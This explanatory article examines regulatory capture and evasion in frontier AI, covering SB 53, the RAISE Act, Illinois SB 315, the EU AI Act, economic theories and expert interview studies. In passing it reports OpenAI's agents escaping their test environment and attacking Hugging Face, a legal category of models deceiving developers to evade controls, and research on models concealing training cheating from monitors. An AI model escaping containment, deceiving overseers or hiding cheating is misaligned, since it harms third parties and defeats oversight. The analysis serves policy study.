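# Regulatory capture and corporate evasion of oversight in frontier AI development

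## What regulatory capture and evasion mean, and who oversees AI developers

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that results from industry influence on policymakers and goes against the public interest. Social scientists have studied it since 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that established firms can turn regulation to their own profit, and the term is now common in debates about artificial intelligence. The firms in those debates are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does, and the first laws governing them rely heavily on documents the companies write. Regulators therefore have to judge when they can believe what a developer tells them, and the public has to judge when it can believe that the rules serve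 its interests.

Regulatory capture and evasion can each occur without the other. A company may tell a regulator the truth under a rule that its lobbyists have weakened, or it may lie to a regulator enforcing a sound rule.

### When influence becomes capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a two-part test for regulatory capture from earlier social science. A policy outcome counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through a particular mechanism, such as lobbying, hiring former officials or setting the agenda. Agenda-setting came up most often in the paper's expert interviews.

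Lobbying alone therefore does not count as regulatory capture. OpenAI lobbied in 2025 against SB 53, California's bill on frontier AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Failing to stop a good bill is not capture. It is industry influence, a broader term that covers any attempt by companies to affect policy, whether or not the public is harmed. Wei and colleagues consider some of this influence desirable because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

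A bad rule alone does not qualify either. Suppose a legislature, on its own staff's advice, applied a safety law only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and more efficient training methods soon made it possible to build dangerous models below that threshold. The public would be worse off, but no company would have caused the problem.

Commentators on AI mostly use "capture" in Stigler's sense, to mean incumbents supporting rules, such as licensing, that new entrants cannot afford. Recent scholarship, including that of Wei and colleagues, uses the word more broadly, to include rules too weak to protect the public, or no rules at all. The same company can be suspected of both within a year. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, with mandatory monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs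 the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. Both can be true, and if the stricter rule left the public better off, it would fail the first part of the test for capture even if OpenAI had wanted it for selfish reasons.

The damage can also occur outside the text of a statute. Regulators can make exceptions for a favored firm, a legislature can leave an agency without the money to enforce its rules, and a weak federal law can displace stronger state laws.

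Capture is much harder to document than influence because both parts of the test are hard to prove, as the history of SB 53 shows. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, and that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), caps the fine at $1 million per violation. Whether these changes improved the bill or gutted it depends partly on whether one expects large fines to drive out useful research. Wei and colleagues decline to settle such disputes because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. Even a critic who is sure that the public lost would still have to show that the cuts resulted from company pressure rather than a legislator's own doubts or fear of a veto.

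### Evading a rule that stands

Capture changes a rule or how officials enforce it. Evasion defeats a rule's purpose while the rule stays in force, and it can be legal. For example, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer could legally evade it by stopping a training run just short of that figure, purely to keep an equally dangerous model outside the law.

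Much evasion works by controlling what an overseer knows. Concealment is withholding information that an overseer needs or has a right to. Misreporting is giving an overseer or the public false or misleading information. In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes unproven allegations of both concealment and misreporting against OpenAI. On concealment, it alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. On misreporting, it alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such agents under strict control and constant oversight, but had ignored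 or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents were already outside the test environment.

Test gaming means making a product do well under test conditions in a way that does not carry over to ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example. Their software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

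Keeping these apart matters because a check that works on one can be useless on another. A subpoena or a whistleblower can bring out a concealed document, but neither does much to catch a plausible number that is wrong. To catch that, somebody has to repeat the measurement. Repeating the official measurement will not expose test gaming, however, because the product will pass again.

Evasion and capture overlap more than their definitions suggest. Wei and colleagues list "information management" as a mechanism of influence, in which companies selectively share, withhold or falsify information that would reach policymakers. A company that hides an accident from an inspector evades a rule, and its silence may also contribute to capture if it leads legislators to believe that no rule is necessary.

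Another of their mechanisms, "private regulator capture", concerns influence over private bodies that do regulatory work, such as auditors and standards organizations. It becomes a risk under delegated oversight, where the company, or a private body it pays, does checking that a public authority would otherwise do. AI law already includes a good deal of delegated oversight.

### Oversight in December 2026

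The United States has no federal statute that imposes safety duties on frontier developers, and the White House accord of September 2026 is not a statute. Three states have passed their own laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

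| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
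| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three state laws also set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for developers to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws share much of their wording and a common design, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison, describes as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each covers models above the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury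 of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they will test models for severe risks and respond to those risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements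 about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, as in the other two states. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that fine.

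California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which the Legislature recognized four kinds. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face apparently fitted none of these. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, and the details became public only because OpenAI and outside investigators released them, according to the news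 site Mission Local. On Snow's reading, a company can lose control of hundreds of agents and comply with SB 53 without reporting it to the state.

The framework rule is a mild form of delegated oversight. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can make it easier to comply with by promising less. If it materially weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can complain, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a new model, and OpenAI rejected the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

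**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, and it is closer to California's than the earlier text was, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The remaining differences mostly favor the regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or as soon as it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for a slow internal inquiry. A New York developer that wants its own timetable for reports on internal use needs the office's agreement. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years, listing their owners and contact persons, and pay a share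 of the office's running costs, which partly addresses the worry about underfunded agencies.

**Illinois.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirements for the disclosure statement and incident reports take effect with the law in January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework takes effect a year later. Illinois stands out for requiring an external auditor, a person or firm outside the company that checks its controls or claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to retain one each year from 1 January 2028.

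The developer picks the auditor and pays it. To limit conflicts of interest, the act bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor must also see unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the law, but the company may restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency rules and assesses its internal controls. This checks whether the company does what it has promised, so a company with modest promises could pass with a dangerous model. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The Attorney General and the emergency management agency have a right to the report on request, also with redactions.

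The public sees less than the regulators do. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and instead require yearly summaries without company names. The first summaries are due in California from January 2027, in New York from 2028 and in Illinois by 2029. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. This gives regulators a second source inside the company, but the public still relies mainly on what the company publishes.

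**The European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice from 2025 calls for an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

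Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine these providers. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, using its own staff or experts it appoints, so it does not have to rely on an auditor chosen by the company.

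## Economic theories of capture, compliance and disclosure

A government that can fine companies and ban products can use those powers to help an industry as well as to restrain it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the starting point for most later work on regulatory capture, Stigler argued that industries normally acquire regulation and that the state runs it mainly for their benefit. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler offered an explanation of how a few companies can defeat a public that vastly outnumbers them.

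### Why a few companies can outbid the public

Stigler treated regulation as something that political parties sell to industries in exchange for votes, campaign contributions and other help. Voters could stop a bad deal if they knew about it. But they choose a representative only every few years, based on many issues at once, so they gain little from studying any one of them.

Suppose a rule would bring five companies $100 million each and cost 200 million people $3 each. The public would lose $600 million so that the companies could gain $500 million. Each company would have reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, but few people would give up an afternoon to save $3. The companies would also find it easier to organize, because a group of five notices when a member doesn't pay its share of the lobbying, while almost everyone in a group of millions can leave the work to somebody else.

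On this account, industries mostly want protection from new competitors. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps them out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk lines since 1938. He also cited oil import quotas, which were costing consumers $5 billion a year. By his figures, refiners would have gained as much from half that sum in cash if they had not had to share it with new firms.

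Compulsory licensing of AI developers would fit this pattern. Current state laws fit it badly, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and spare most new entrants. Stigler explained such cases by arguing that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which is why the oil quotas gave the smallest refiners 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. But a theory that can explain both rules that burden small firms and rules that spare them is hard to refute.

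Stigler's own tests gave mixed results. One concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits where trucks competed with them, mainly on short hauls, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were indeed higher in states with more farm trucks, longer rail hauls and better roads. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a legislature that ignored both railroads and farmers would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads. A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, gave even weaker results, which Stigler called "not robust".

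Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, kept the idea of a political market but dropped the single winner. The regulator in this model wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who gain from the regulation, f is the probability that a gainer supports the regulator, and h is the probability that a loser opposes the regulator. Each further dollar given to the industry wins less support than the one before, and each further dollar taken from consumers provokes more opposition, so the regulator stops where the added support equals the added opposition.

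That point comes before the industry's profit reaches its maximum. Near the maximum, a small price cut costs the companies almost nothing and still pleases consumers, so a regulator who needs votes will always make it. The price therefore settles between the competitive level and the monopoly level. It would reach the monopoly level only if consumers did not react to higher prices at all, and would fall to the competitive level only if the industry's profits bought no support.

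Peltzman was writing about prices, but his reasoning may also apply to safety rules, because a laxer rule saves companies money and exposes everyone else to more risk. If it does, public attention matters as much as lobbying budgets. An event like the attack on Hugging Face makes the public more likely to oppose lax rules, and the regulator should then side with the public more, even if companies spend as much as ever. The shift could reverse once people lose interest. Peltzman also predicted that regulators favor producers in depressions and consumers in good times. Nobody has shown that this holds for AI safety, where a boom might just as easily make legislators afraid of interrupting it.

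### When the regulator knows more than the legislature

In Stigler's and Peltzman's models, the regulator has no private information to hide. In the model in Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (a 1988 working paper, published as a journal article in 1991), industries pay the regulator to conceal what it knows.

The model has three parties: a firm, an agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the terms for both. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. An efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one, accept the more generous terms that an inefficient firm would need, and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's type. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and report that it found nothing. An efficient firm will reward the agency for hiding the proof,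 either by offering cash or the prospect of a job, or by sparing it public criticism.

Congress can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency for reporting. The reward has to satisfy this condition:

reward ≥ firm's gain from silence ÷ (1 + λ)

The term λ measures how much the firm wastes in passing benefits to officials. If an official's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and the firm must spend $2 for every $1 of benefit the official receives, then λ is 1 and a reward of $5 million is enough. A ban on officials taking jobs with regulated companies works by raising λ. Because rewards are expensive, Congress also reduces what the firm can gain from silence. When Congress knows nothing about the firm's technology, it offers terms closer to reimbursement of costs, which leave an efficient firm less to gain by posing as inefficient but also give the firm less reason to cut its costs.

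In Laffont and Tirole's model, a group's power depends on more than its money. The agency can sell only its silence, so only groups that benefit from an uninformed Congress have reason to buy it. An uninformed Congress orders less output, which helps local residents who want a polluting plant to produce less, but not consumers who want more of the firm's product. Consumers therefore have no power, however well they organize. The better the residents organize, the more profit the firm keeps, as long as Congress cannot do without the plant. Laffont and Tirole called the residents and the firm "objective accomplices".

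State oversight of AI in the US resembles the arrangement in Laffont and Tirole's model. If an official played down a serious incident report as a favor to a developer, a legislator reading the anonymous yearly summary would be unlikely to notice. The model's main weakness is its assumption that Congress is benevolent, which Laffont and Tirole admitted was an oversimplification. This assumption rules out lobbying of the legislature itself, such as OpenAI's campaign against SB 53.

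### Capture through ideas and through paperwork

The theories discussed so far assume that regulators want something for themselves, such as votes or a future job. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* describes regulators who adopt the industry's view for reasons other than self-interest or considered beliefs about policy. According to ProMarket, a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kwak argued that regulators more readily accept positions from people they see as members of their own group, and that status and social relationships also influence them. Kwak thought that before the 2008 crisis, banks had won over federal agencies partly by persuading them that deregulation served the public. Engstrom (2013) called this kind of influence a "creeping colonization of ideas".

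Cultural capture in AI is much easier to imagine than to prove. An official who trained with a developer's researchers might trust their reading of a test result without any thought of joining the company, but the researchers might also be right. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture apart from ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that any regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it, and that data on who is friends with whom are scarce.

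In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency hides information from Congress. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, identified the opposite problem, in which the agency has more information than it can use. Congress and the courts have failed to make participants in rulemaking filter what they submit, and participants have an incentive to send too much rather than too little. A company that can afford to file thousands of technical pages therefore gains an advantage over an understaffed agency or a small public-interest group, even if everything it files is true.

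Too much information can undermine laws that rely on disclosure. Suppose a developer publishes a 400-page risk assessment in which two sentences on page 310 describe a failed safeguard. An office with three analysts may miss them even though the developer withheld nothing. Requiring more documents would help against concealment but worsen the overload Wagner describes.

### How much proof a charge of capture needs

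Because capture can happen in so many ways, almost any friendly contact between officials and an industry looks suspicious. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the collection that includes Kwak's chapter, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars and journalists too often go no further than suspicion. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney reasoned that such a commission would come to favor the railroads' view more as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the Commission, though it shows only that one corporate lawyer expected them to.

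Carpenter and Moss blame part of this habit on Stigler, who wanted to infer the true purpose of a law from its effects. Every regulation moves money around, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so anyone who goes looking for winners will find some. Their own definition is stricter than the two-part test of Wei and colleagues. Regulation has to turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and the industry must have meant it to. Someone who alleges capture should supply:

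- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- proof that the industry intended the shift and did enough to explain a good part of it.

Neither a motive nor a benefit to companies is enough on its own to meet this standard. The same standard applies to cultural capture. If officials grew fonder of AI companies, that would count as capture only if the companies had set out to make it happen and the public was worse off.

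The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss name only one case that comes close to meeting it, Stigler's airline board, and they find the proof incomplete even there. They accept that they will miss some real capture because they think false alarms are far more common. That trade-off is awkward for AI because evidence of intent usually sits in a company's own files, so the companies that hide their files best will tend to escape a finding of capture. The definition is more useful for judging what a researcher has established than for presuming that an unproven case is innocent.

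Careless diagnosis of capture can also lead critics to recommend the wrong remedy. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation or so badly served that the policy needs complete replacement, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Weak capture is a reason to repair a rule and keep it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler to support the claim that laws written specially for AI and other new technologies will entrench the largest companies, and argues that general law on matters such as fraud and injury is mostly sufficient. The prediction may be right, but the recommendation also requires showing that the capture would be strong and that the same companies would not profit even more from the absence of special rules. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases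 where an industry gets rules weakened for its own benefit, and they think much of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about such cases.

### When breaking a rule pays

A company can also leave the rule alone and ignore it. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits. Applied to a company that cares only about profit, the reasoning is that it breaks a rule when

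gain from the violation > probability of detection × penalty

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. The comparison uses Anthropic because its securities filing provides a recent figure, and does not imply that the company breaks rules.

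Suppose that obeying a safety rule would delay a new model by a week and cost a company of this size 1% of the week's revenue, or $13 million. Even if the state were certain to catch the violation, the fine would be a thirteenth of the gain, so better detection alone could not deter it. With even odds of detection, the fine would have to reach $26 million to match the gain on average. The true cost of the delay could be lower, because revenue is not profit (Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter) and some of the delayed sales would arrive later. But even a tenth of that cost, $1.3 million, would exceed the fine.

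But a violation can cost a company more than the fine. People harmed by a model may sue for damages far larger than a statutory fine. A court can order a company to stop, as California's Attorney General has requested in the case against OpenAI, and a company of Anthropic's size would lose $1.3 billion in revenue from a single week without sales. Business customers may leave a developer they no longer trust. Engineers who object to a decision may resign or go to the authorities, which makes detection more likely and adds to the cost.

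Some managers would also obey the rule even if nobody were watching, because they think it right or because they fear the same dangers as the legislature. So although a $1 million fine adds very little to large developers' reasons for obeying the law, it does not follow that they will routinely break it. Becker's condition can also underestimate violations, because an executive whose bonus depends on a launch date may break a rule even when the company as a whole stands to lose.

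The obvious remedy is a larger fine, but that can backfire if companies are able to hide what they do. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, worked out the condition for AI models in training, where a monitor catches some cheating and the developer penalizes what it catches. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating whenever

(detection rate for open cheating − detection rate for concealed cheating) × penalty > cost of concealment

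Hochberg writes about training models, where the "penalty" is a loss of reward, so the argument applies to companies only by analogy. But the arithmetic is the same for a profit-seeking firm. Suppose a violation earns a company $5 million. The state detects it 80% of the time if the company does it openly and 20% of the time if the company spends $2 million on hiding it. The company's expected profit, in millions of dollars, then depends on the fine as follows.

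| Fine | Obey | Violate openly | Violate and conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| $10 million | 0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| $20 million | 0 | −11.0 | −1.0 |

The company violates the law openly if the fine is $1 million, conceals its violations if the fine is $10 million, and obeys only if the fine exceeds $15 million. A legislature that raised the fine from $1 million to $10 million would see recorded violations fall by three quarters and might conclude that the law was working, although the company would be breaking it as often as before. With the $10 million fine, the company would obey if the state caught just over 30% of concealed violations instead of 20%, so protecting whistleblowers could have the same effect as a larger fine. Catching more concealed violations would change nothing with the $1 million fine, because the company has no need to hide.

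### When reporting oneself pays

The AI laws rely on companies to report their own incidents. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell show that an offender will self-report only if the penalty for doing so is lower than the punishment they can expect if they stay silent.

If an offense carries a $10 million penalty and a 20% chance of detection, the expected punishment is $2 million. A company that has committed the offense will report itself if doing so reduces the penalty to $1.9 million, but not if it would still owe the full $10 million. The reduction hardly changes deterrence, since breaking the rule still costs about $2 million on average. The state saves money because it no longer has to investigate companies that have confessed, and offenders who dislike risk are better off because their penalty is certain.

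Reporting an incident under the AI laws differs from confessing to an offense, because the incident may have broken no law and the offense is failing to report it. But a developer can still compare the expected fine for staying silent with the cost of reporting. If New York had a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $200,000. A lawsuit or lost government contract resulting from a report could easily cost more. Smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine under the state laws, so their expected fine is zero, and any cost of reporting favors silence unless conscience or some other penalty weighs against it.

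Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning also offers a legitimate reason to keep incident reports confidential. Companies have less to lose by reporting in confidence, so the state should receive more reports. But the public learns less, and Laffont and Tirole's problem gets worse because hardly anyone outside the office that holds the reports can check what it knows. Reducing penalties for companies that report promptly would also give them less to lose, without these drawbacks. Hochberg similarly found that in AI training, rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible can displace concealed cheating, if the reward exceeds the reward for cheating. The developer also has to check some of the reports to avoid rewarding false ones.

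### What outsiders can infer from silence

One line of theory suggests that forced disclosure may be unnecessary. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a company may reveal everything voluntarily if its audience treats silence as bad news.

Suppose many developers test their models for safety and get scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If customers first assume that silent developers score 50 on average, every developer above 50 will publish. Customers will then realize that only scores below 50 remain hidden and lower their estimate to 25, so developers between 25 and 50 will publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very lowest scores have nothing to gain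 by publishing, and customers can infer that any silent developer is one of them.

The result holds only under strict conditions. Publishing must be free or nearly free. Customers must notice what is missing and care about it, which is a lot to expect of someone choosing a chatbot. Companies must also be unable to lie or be deterred from lying, and laws against false statements help deter them.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) adds the condition that the audience must know that the company has the information. If each developer in the example has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did, a silent developer may have a bad score or no score at all. Customers who assumed the worst would underestimate the untested developers, so their estimate of a silent developer's score stops falling at about 41. Every tested developer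 that scores below 41 can then stay silent and be treated as if it had scored about 41. The cutoff drops to 24 if customers believe that 90% of developers have run the test, and reaches zero only if they are certain that all of them have.

Redactions create a similar doubt, because they may hide a trade secret or a bad result. SB 53 removes some of the uncertainty by requiring risk summaries for released models, since a missing summary would be noticeable. But a year without reported incidents may mean that nothing went wrong, that the company failed to notice, or that it decided not to tell anyone. Companies in Dye's model do not choose whether to learn their scores, but real ones can choose how hard to look for problems, and a duty to report that begins only with discovery gives them some reason not to look very hard. Requiring the tests themselves, or making each company state under penalty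 whether it ran them, would stop companies from using ignorance as an excuse.

In these models, capture and concealment are most rewarding when the public is inattentive, regulators know things that legislators cannot check, fines are small, reports are costly and outsiders cannot tell what a company has tested. Much of this describes frontier AI in 2026. Theory cannot establish how often companies act on these incentives, as Laffont and Tirole's work shows. In their main model nobody pays a bribe, because Congress foresees the danger and designs the agency's rewards to prevent it. The same incentives could therefore lead to a captured agency or an honest one, depending on how careful the legislature is. The probability of detection is also hard to estimate, because undetected violations are not counted.

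## Expert interviews and coded texts on AI industry influence

Economic theory describes when influence should be profitable for a company. Researchers have studied what AI companies actually do by interviewing people who work on AI policy and analyzing news reports, company statements and letters to regulators.

They had reason to expect a good deal of influence. Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which Metcalf means powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson cites the paper for three features that make AI and other high-tech industries especially prone to capture: they innovate quickly, they know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A regulator who understands one model may still need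 the developer's help to understand the next. These features don't establish that AI companies have captured their regulators.

### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviewees worked at think tanks in the EU or the UK. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models, so nobody from those companies could dispute the interviewees' accounts or offer an innocent explanation.

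The interviewer asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve and which companies were trying to shape it, then showed them a table of mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most. The final version of the table lists 15 mechanisms. Wei and colleagues found that agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in nine. Media capture came up in seven, as did the status of industry figures, which can influence officials who want to be close to a famous chief executive.

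**Agenda-setting** means steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Interviewees said companies regularly told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. Companies also ran workshops for policymakers on which risks deserved attention. An AI ethics researcher complained that military, police and surveillance uses were ignored because of the focus on generated text and images. Others thought companies preferred to argue over technical details, where they have the most data. One compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

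**Advocacy** covers direct contact with policymakers, including private meetings, dinners and formal lobbying. Elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and large companies may have more influence than small ones over an association's demands. Officials may take an association's position to be the view of the whole industry. One interviewee called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence".

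**Academic capture** is influence over researchers who in turn influence policy. Companies can gain this influence without paying anyone to change their mind, by funding professors who already agree with them or inviting those professors onto advisory boards. Academics who study large models also depend on companies for computing power, which favors research that is useful to those companies. At a conference on fairness in computing, one interviewee asked a small circle of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

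Interviewees' examples of **information management** included OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies staying silent about their training data and claiming to know nothing about working conditions at the suppliers that label it. Companies also publicized hand-picked examples of responsible use, which made regulation look less necessary.

These counts show how many interviews a mechanism came up in, not how often companies used it or how well it worked. Showing people a list of mechanisms also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Still, the experts did not endorse everything they saw. Only one raised information overload, Wagner's concern. None said that companies were using private threats, or suggested that officials identified with AI companies the way Kwak described bank regulators identifying with banks.

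Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all, whereas Metcalf worries about safety rules that enrich powerful companies. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought AI developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not managed to commercialize their products, a reason that no longer holds, given Anthropic's revenue. A former congressional staffer described a motive that may still apply. A large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

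Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and community empowerment, so they would have struggled to agree on which outcomes harmed the public. The interviews offer informed beliefs about how companies exert influence, but hardly any cases in which an interviewee could trace a harmful rule to a company's efforts. Two experts independently named Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. His case establishes a motive and an attempt, but showing capture would also require evidence that his lobbying changed the Act and that the change left the public worse off.

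### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Several interviewees worried that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, would set the agenda for later laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops this concern using company statements and a framework that Tim Wu devised in 2003 to explain file-sharing networks. Wu argued that software can reduce the law's burden on a company through "avoidance", either by making violations harder to detect or by achieving the same result through conduct the law does not cover. A company can also seek "change" in the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge add that safety and privacy technologies can serve both avoidance and change.

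Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2018, Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertising with purchases in shops by comparing encrypted records. Google said the encryption kept each company from seeing personally identifiable information about the other's users. Privacy laws generally apply to identifiable data, so a company can argue that these laws do not cover such a system, even though it helps advertisers influence the same shoppers.

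This would be evasion only if it defeated the purpose of the law. Yew and Judge leave that open and do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people. Good encryption may satisfy a law meant to stop companies from identifying individual shoppers, but if the law is meant to limit how companies profile and influence people, encryption may not address the problem at all.

On the subject of change, Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, in which chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of AI evaluations was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help such evaluations mature. Yew and Judge argue that claims like these direct regulators toward voluntary standards and present companies as the technical authorities.

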